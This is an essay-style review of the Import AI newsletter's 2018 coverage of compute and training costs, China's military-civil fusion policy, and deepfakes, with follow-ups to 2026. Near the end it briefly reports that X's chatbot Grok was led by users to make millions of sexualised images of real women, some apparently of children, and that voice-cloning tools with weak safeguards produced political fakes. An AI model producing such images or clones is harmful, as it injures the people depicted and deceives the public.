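A week later he reported contrary evidence from fast.ai, a small group that teaches deep learning. It had worked with Yaroslav Bulatov of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to train a network on ImageNet in 18 minutes for $40. They rented 128 GPUs from Amazon, bidding for spare capacity, and kept the software as simple as possible. They trained first on small, blurry versions of the pictures and later on sharper ones. They also stopped cropping every picture to a square, which saved 23% of the time. The run took about 38 GPU-hours, against roughly 225 for Tencent's,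 though fast.ai had newer, faster chips.

Jeremy Howard, fast.ai's co-founder, used the announcement to dispute one of Clark's recent comments about compute. Howard argued that the field's most useful ideas had not needed big machines. He listed several, including dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them) and the LSTM, the memory network later used in OpenAI Five. Clark printed the argument fairly and called it interesting, but said his intuition was still that large compute might matter. He promised to write more and "lay out some verifiable predictions" that might prove him wrong.

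No such list appears in the newsletter over the rest of the year. The closest thing is Clark's description, in issue 125, of OpenAI research on how far a training job can usefully be spread across chips. The research used a quantity called the noise scale, whose simple form is tr(Σ)/|G|². G is the average adjustment to the model across the training examples, and tr(Σ) measures how much the adjustments for individual examples vary. When they vary a lot, averaging over a bigger batch is useful, and more chips help. Harder tasks tended to have a higher noise scale, which suggested that demand for hardware would grow. Clark hoped that policymakers could use such measurements to anticipate future systems, but he still hadn't made a prediction specific enough for Howard to check.

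Automated network design was the obvious place to test the disagreement, because the computer was supposed to come up with the ideas. In issue 106, Clark described MnasNet, a Google system that designed networks for phones by weighing accuracy against speed. It reached 76.13% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.5% for an earlier automated design, and he predicted a "rich get richer" effect. In issue 108, he summarised a survey of the field, which had taken off after a Google project that used 800 GPUs.

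The evidence in the newsletter was mixed. The survey found that later methods had reduced the computing needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. In issue 129, in January 2019, Clark reported that a search on a harder vision task took three days on one GPU. In the same issue as the fast.ai run, he covered an attempt by Google to evolve a replacement for backpropagation, the procedure from the 1980s that works out how each connection in a network contributed to an error. The attempt used a great deal of computing, and the evolved versions learned faster at first but were no better after 100 passes through the data.

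Howard was right about where ideas come from, and BERT is a good example. Its designers built on the Transformer, whose inventors had trained their biggest model on a single machine with eight GPUs. They also built on ULMFiT, a method for pre-training a language model and then fine-tuning it, which Howard and Sebastian Ruder had published earlier in 2018. Clark named ULMFiT as one of the sources in his item on BERT.

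But ULMFiT had learned from about 100 million words, and BERT from more than thirty times as many. Google also found that a larger BERT did better even on tasks with only a few thousand labelled examples, where one might have expected a big network to memorise the examples and learn nothing general. RoBERTa kept the same basic design, trained it longer on ten times as much text, and beat BERT comfortably. The ideas came from small experiments, but it took much larger ones to show how valuable they were. Clark may have been wrong to look for the effect of compute in automatically designed networks, since the clearest example was a fairly simple network made bigger.

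### More of the same, through the winter

Clark kept returning to the subject. In issue 111, he described how Facebook trained a leading English-to-German translation system in 85 minutes on 128 GPUs, and he expected such speed to give those who had it a compounding advantage. Two weeks later, he covered a Tencent system that needed about 3,000 processors to beat the built-in opponents in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. BigGAN, an image generator covered in issue 114, owed much of its quality to scale.

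In November, Sony cut the record time for training on ImageNet to 224 seconds, down from about 29 hours in late 2015. Sony reported efficiency of 66.67% with 2,720 GPUs and 52.47% with 3,264. If the percentages are comparable, the larger cluster did slightly less useful work than the smaller one. Clark noted the diminishing returns, but he was more interested in how quickly a company with such a machine could try out ideas.

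BERT appeared again in issue 127. Google researchers had been training a team of programs to reword search queries, and found that adding an unmodified BERT to rank the documents improved results by 50 to 100% on three tests. Clark predicted that big companies would be tempted to replace hand-written software with a few enormous models, each used for many purposes, which is a good description of what happened over the next few years.

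### What it costs now

Training a model like BERT now costs so little that people who could not afford it in 2018 can do it today. *MosaicBERT* (Portes, Trott, Havens and colleagues, 2023) matched the smaller BERT's original GLUE score after just over an hour of training on eight GPUs, for about $20. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent less than $100 to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's much larger language model of 2019. He estimated that the original had cost about $43,000 to train.

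They can't afford today's equivalent, and the gap between Clark's two camps has grown much wider since he named them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent about half a billion dollars training its Grok 4 model, some 70,000 times the lower estimate for BERT-Large. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to the AI Index's 2025 report.

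Costs did not rise as fast as one item in the newsletter suggested they might. In issue 127, van der Merwe reported an analysis in which the price of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and would reach about 1% of US GDP within five or six years, which would have been nearly $300 billion by 2024. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs had grown only about 2.4 times a year since 2016. The analysis in the newsletter was meant to show that the trend could not last, and it was right about that, but it was wrong to suggest that progress would slow early and disappoint.

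The models that companies release have become much better. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. This is the strongest evidence against "feudalism", since people outside the big companies can use models that are only slightly behind the best. But they can't necessarily make such models, and the companies that make the leading open ones have a lot of hardware. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for its thrift, put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Running an open model can take a lot of hardware too. V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as BERT-Large, and at one byte each they don't fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

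The US has adopted, on a small scale, the political remedy that Clark wanted in issue 122. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on large computers. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia provide some of that time. Clark had noticed an early example of corporate help in September 2018, when a Chinese furnishing company lent its computer clusters to researchers at Imperial College London, and wondered whether it would become a pattern.

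## China's AI policy and deepfakes

Chinese companies carried out some of the largest training runs that *Import AI* covered in 2018. Clark and van der Merwe both wrote about what the Chinese government wanted from AI, and about fakes that could pass for real people. On these subjects they had to predict how governments, companies and criminals would behave, which is harder than judging a research paper.

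### A state-led "gamble"

In issue 102, on 9 July, Clark summarised an article on military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing technology jointly for military and civilian use. You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote the article. Tsinghua was building a High-End Laboratory for Military Intelligence, where military requirements would guide some of the basic research. It had also created a laboratory for brain science and AI with weaker military links, and a master's degree that combined computing with law.

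Clark left out the article's most striking example, which appears in *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a partial translation on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank. One Tsinghua team had more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) from a body under China's Central Military Commission for a project on humans and machines fighting together. The same team had won all three contests in a Google competition on attacking and defending neural networks.

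Clark wrote that Western governments relied on classified research, contracts from agencies such as DARPA, and partnerships with companies. Because companies spent far more than the state, civilian AI had moved well ahead of military AI. China's "gamble" was that a state-led strategy would bring AI into both civilian and military use faster. He expected the outcome to help determine the balance of power in the 21st century.

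The military side of China's AI policy has had some success. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) that military-civil fusion had made rapid progress in defence AI by using commercial advances. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied how the Chinese military draws on civilian AI, and McFaul called the "sheer ambition" of its plans surprising. But both studies relied on procurement records, which are better evidence of what an army wants than of how well the technology works.

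"State-led" describes the civilian side less accurately. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and private companies built most of China's other leading models. The government still helped, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* credits decades of local policy support for the success of DeepSeek and five other technology companies in Hangzhou. This support was often wasteful. The commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists inefficiency among China's main handicaps, and speakers at a panel described in IST's *How China Builds AI Power* thought Beijing often accepted duplication and overcapacity in exchange for fast experimentation.

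The policy also had a drawback that Clark didn't mention. US officials cited military-civil fusion as a reason for restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024). They argued that anything a Chinese company learned to build was likely to reach the army.

### Baidu, CloudWalk and Google

Van der Merwe wrote most of the items about companies. In issue 103, he covered a report by Elsa Kania, who had also translated the Tsinghua article, on the risks of research partnerships with China. One of her examples was the search company Baidu's work with CETC, a state-owned defence conglomerate. Kania wanted organisations to assess their existing partnerships and watch for links to foreign militaries. Van der Merwe thought this wise, but added that managing the risks of AI would also require international cooperation.

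Sixteen weeks later, in issue 119, Van der Merwe reported that Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a consortium that develops ethical practices and already included the big US technology companies. His two-sentence item gives no opinion and doesn't repeat the obvious objection, Baidu's work with CETC, which he had already published. Baidu left the partnership in 2020, blaming the cost of membership and financial pressure.

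His item on CloudWalk, in issue 105, is much better. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, had agreed to provide mass face recognition to the government of Zimbabwe, and would get access to a database meant to hold millions of Zimbabweans' faces. Zimbabwe had no law protecting biometric data. Van der Merwe pointed out that the faces were valuable because CloudWalk could train its software on a broader racial mix, and that an authoritarian government was buying surveillance technology and "paying for it with their citizens' data".

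Another item in the same issue helps explain why a company would want such data. The American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's face recognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 2,500 mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Non-white members accounted for 39% of the false matches, a figure Van der Merwe mistakenly gave as their error rate. Their error rate was closer to 10%, about twice the average.

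The US put CloudWalk on a trade blacklist in 2020 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, not over the Zimbabwean deal. It is still unclear how much face data CloudWalk received. Zimbabwe passed a data protection law in 2021, but that was three years after the deal, and the law is very unlikely to have recovered any data already sent.

In issue 106, van der Merwe reported a leak about Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, where it had not offered one since 2010. The new one would block sites and searches about human rights, democracy and protests. Two months earlier, Google had promised not to build AI that violated widely accepted principles of human rights, after staff objected to its work for the Pentagon on Project Maven. Van der Merwe wondered whether staff would rebel again.

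They did, and van der Merwe followed the story. In issue 112 he covered the resignation of a senior scientist, reportedly one of five people to resign. In issue 114 he reported that Google had confirmed to the US Senate that the project, called Dragonfly, existed. He wrote that Google now faced some critics who were worried about censorship and others who were suspicious that it would work with China so soon after dropping Maven. In December The Intercept reported that the engineers had lost an important source of data because of a dispute with Google's own privacy staff, and in July 2019 a Google executive told senators that the company had ended the project. Van der Merwe had been right to watch the employees, although the public protests were only part of the reason the project ended.

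### Xi Jinping's two Politburo sessions

On 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the roughly 25 people at the top of the Communist Party. Clark covered it in issue 120, using a translation by New America, a Washington think tank. Xi called AI a strategic technology that would help China "gain the initiative" in global competition. He wanted more basic research, and saw China's vast data and huge market as advantages. He also told officials to study the risks and make AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

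Clark's summary was fair but selective. In the official account that New America translated, Xi also told officials to keep core AI technologies in China's own hands and asked for research on the law, ethics and social effects of AI. The Chinese word translated as "secure", *anquan*, also means "safe", so Xi's phrase could cover accidents as well as threats to the state.

Seven weeks earlier, in issue 113, Clark had reported a letter from Xi to an international technology conference, calling for deeper cooperation between countries on AI. Clark did not compare the letter with the session, although Xi emphasised cooperation to the conference and competition to the party. He concluded from the session that AI might be becoming a "positional geopolitical technology", in which leaders want to show superiority to send rivals a message.

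Clark had other evidence for this. In issue 119 a German politician asked for billions in AI spending so that Germany would not fall behind. In issue 114 a US House subcommittee that Clark had testified before warned that American leadership was no longer guaranteed. It cited a forecast that China would overtake the US in research spending by the end of 2018. China was still behind in 2019, when it spent about $526 billion and the US $656 billion, by the National Science Foundation's count.

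Xi held another Politburo session on AI in April 2025. He again wanted AI to be secure, reliable and controllable, and now asked for systems to monitor it, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The bigger change was that he now saw high-end chips and basic software as what China lacked. He told officials to concentrate on them and to build a system of hardware and software that China could control itself.

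Clark was too optimistic about Chinese chips. In issue 115 he reported that a Huawei phone had scored 6,519 on a new AI benchmark, more than three times the runner-up's 2,053, and took this as evidence of Chinese progress in semiconductors. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chip, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it. The US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and in 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China.

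The US has since relaxed its controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) called this decision the most worrying part of the administration's technology policy. China is still far behind in compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet the best open-weight models are Chinese. Good engineering has partly made up for the shortage of compute, and the outcome of Clark's gamble is still unknown.

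### A complaint about researchers

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording that a neural network has made or altered. In issue 103, Clark complained that AI researchers weren't doing enough about misuse and were "creating unnecessary problems". He was responding to DensePose, Facebook software that maps people's bodies in video, which he thought others could use for surveillance. He also cited Lyrebird, a start-up that cloned voices, and Deep Video Portraits, a research project that could make a politician appear to say things they hadn't said.

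Singularity Hub's *The New AI Tech Turning Heads in Video Manipulation* (2018) describes how Deep Video Portraits let an actor control another person's expressions, eyebrows and head position in a video. The software fitted a three-dimensional model to the faces in videos of both people. It then applied the actor's movements to the other person's model, and a GAN turned the result into realistic frames.

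Clark had made this complaint before. In February, *Import AI #83* (2018) had covered voice cloning from a few audio samples and introduced an item on malicious uses of AI with "IMPENDING PROBLEM KLAXON". But OpenAI, his own employer, was part of the problem. Just above the complaint in issue 103, he invited readers to upload pictures to Glow, a new OpenAI image generator. He did not discuss how anyone might misuse it, though it could make a face smile, age or grow a beard.

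Researchers started to take misuse more seriously. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and then released the model in stages. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked for statements on "potential nefarious uses". In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argued that researchers often can't imagine what could go wrong, a problem that requiring a statement does little to solve. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021.

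### BigGAN and a three-week face generator

In issue 114, on 1 October, Clark wrote that computers could now generate some fake images "indistinguishable from real ones". He was describing BigGAN, which had two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and was trained on batches eight times as large. It produced images of up to 512 by 512 pixels. Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan had done the work at DeepMind, but Clark did not name them because the conference was still reviewing the paper anonymously.

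Clark left out BigGAN's quality scores, which were the best evidence of the advance. One was the Inception Score, exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]). Here p(y|x) is the probabilities an image classifier gives for what a fake picture, x, shows, p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the fakes, and KL measures how different the two are. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures show many different things. BigGAN scored 166, up from a previous best of 52.5, while real photographs scored 233. A second measure compares the statistics of real and fake pictures, and a lower score is better. BigGAN improved that record from 18.65 to 9.6.

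BigGAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and it has a setting that redraws any number too far from zero. This makes the pictures more typical and usually better looking, but also more alike. Clark mistakenly thought the setting let users choose which training pictures to prioritise, for example ones containing ponds. It can't be used to specify the contents of a fake scene.

He concluded that a determined, patient person with the right data could now make photorealistic fakes. But BigGAN had been trained on at least 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, and it generated generic dogs and landscapes, not a chosen politician. Five weeks later, in issue 119, he discussed a more realistic case, a tool that Shaobo Guan had built in three weeks of a fellowship. It generated a random face and let the user adjust features such as hair colour, sideburns and glasses. Guan avoided most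 of the work by starting from a face generator that Nvidia had already trained, then looked for the directions in its random input numbers that corresponded to each feature.

Clark praised Guan for asking what such faces would do to trust in images. He also asked how easy faking had to become before it made economic sense to use it as a weapon, for example against a politician. He thought faking was still "way too hard" for many people to abuse, but was getting cheaper and easier.

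The second half of that judgement was right, but the first half was already wrong for pornography, the most common kind of deepfake, whose makers did not need fakes good enough to swing an election. Reddit had banned the user who gave deepfakes their name, but an article in the AI Incident Database describes the technology as readily available in apps such as FakeApp, which came out in January 2018. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted nearly 8,000 videos online in December 2018 and almost twice as many in September 2019, when 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. Clark's items in issues 103, 114 and 119 don't mention pornography.

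### Propaganda for birds, and a last goodbye

Clark was more imaginative about fakes in his fiction. In the story in issue 110, someone has left "Generative Propaganda Bots" on a small atoll in a disputed zone. The bots observe their surroundings and write propaganda to suit, but the only inhabitants are birds, so they urge the birds to join the "winged strike battalion" and ask whether a neighbour is stealing their eggs. Behind the joke is a serious prediction that such machines will need no human writer, adapt to any audience, and keep running long after they serve any purpose.

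A month later, in issue 115, van der Merwe wrote that California's Senate was considering a bill against bots that hid their artificial identity to influence purchases or votes. The issue came out on 8 October, but Governor Jerry Brown had already signed the bill on 28 September. Van der Merwe gave the correct starting date, July 2019, and sensibly doubted that people with bad intentions would obey the law. He connected the bill with Duplex, Google software that had imitated a human on the phone to book appointments. The law would probably not have applied to those calls, since it covers bots that mislead people online to sell something or influence a vote.

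The story in issue 118 is about a good use of fakes. A lorry kills the narrator's father on a country road, with no cameras or witnesses. The narrator envies people who had a chance to say goodbye, and builds software that simulates a dying person's last moments from records of their life. Wearing a virtual reality headset and a suit that reproduces touch, the narrator kneels beside the simulated father, who says "my child" and dies. The grief becomes easier to bear, but the software made up the narrator's most comforting memory, since nobody knows how the father really died.

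Clark listed the "as-yet-untapped therapeutic opportunities" of synthetic media among his inspirations. Sixteen months later, in February 2020, the South Korean broadcaster MBC showed an attempt at one, in which a mother wearing a headset and touch-sensitive gloves met a simulation of her dead daughter.

### Cheap enough for anyone

Voice cloning was one of the first kinds of fakery to become easy. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs released a test version of a tool that could clone a voice from a few minutes of recorded speech. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) reported that users quickly made fake recordings of Hillary Clinton reading a transphobic text and Bill Gates spreading a falsehood about vaccines. A year later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in a primary. The man who made the recording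 said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar, which answers Clark's question about economics.

Voice-cloning tools had poor safeguards in 2024. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested six tools on politicians' voices, and two of them produced a convincing fake in all 40 tests. ElevenLabs blocked the cloning of American and British politicians, but not of major EU politicians. By then, criminals had found more profitable targets than politicians. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

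Sexual images remained the most widespread harm. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. This required neither the skill that Guan had in 2018 nor three weeks of work. The same campaign group estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

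China regulated synthetic media early, with rules that took effect in January 2023. It now also requires labels on AI-generated content, which Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, goes further because it also covers the companies that supply the software. This is closer to Clark's complaint in issue 103 about the people who build such tools.
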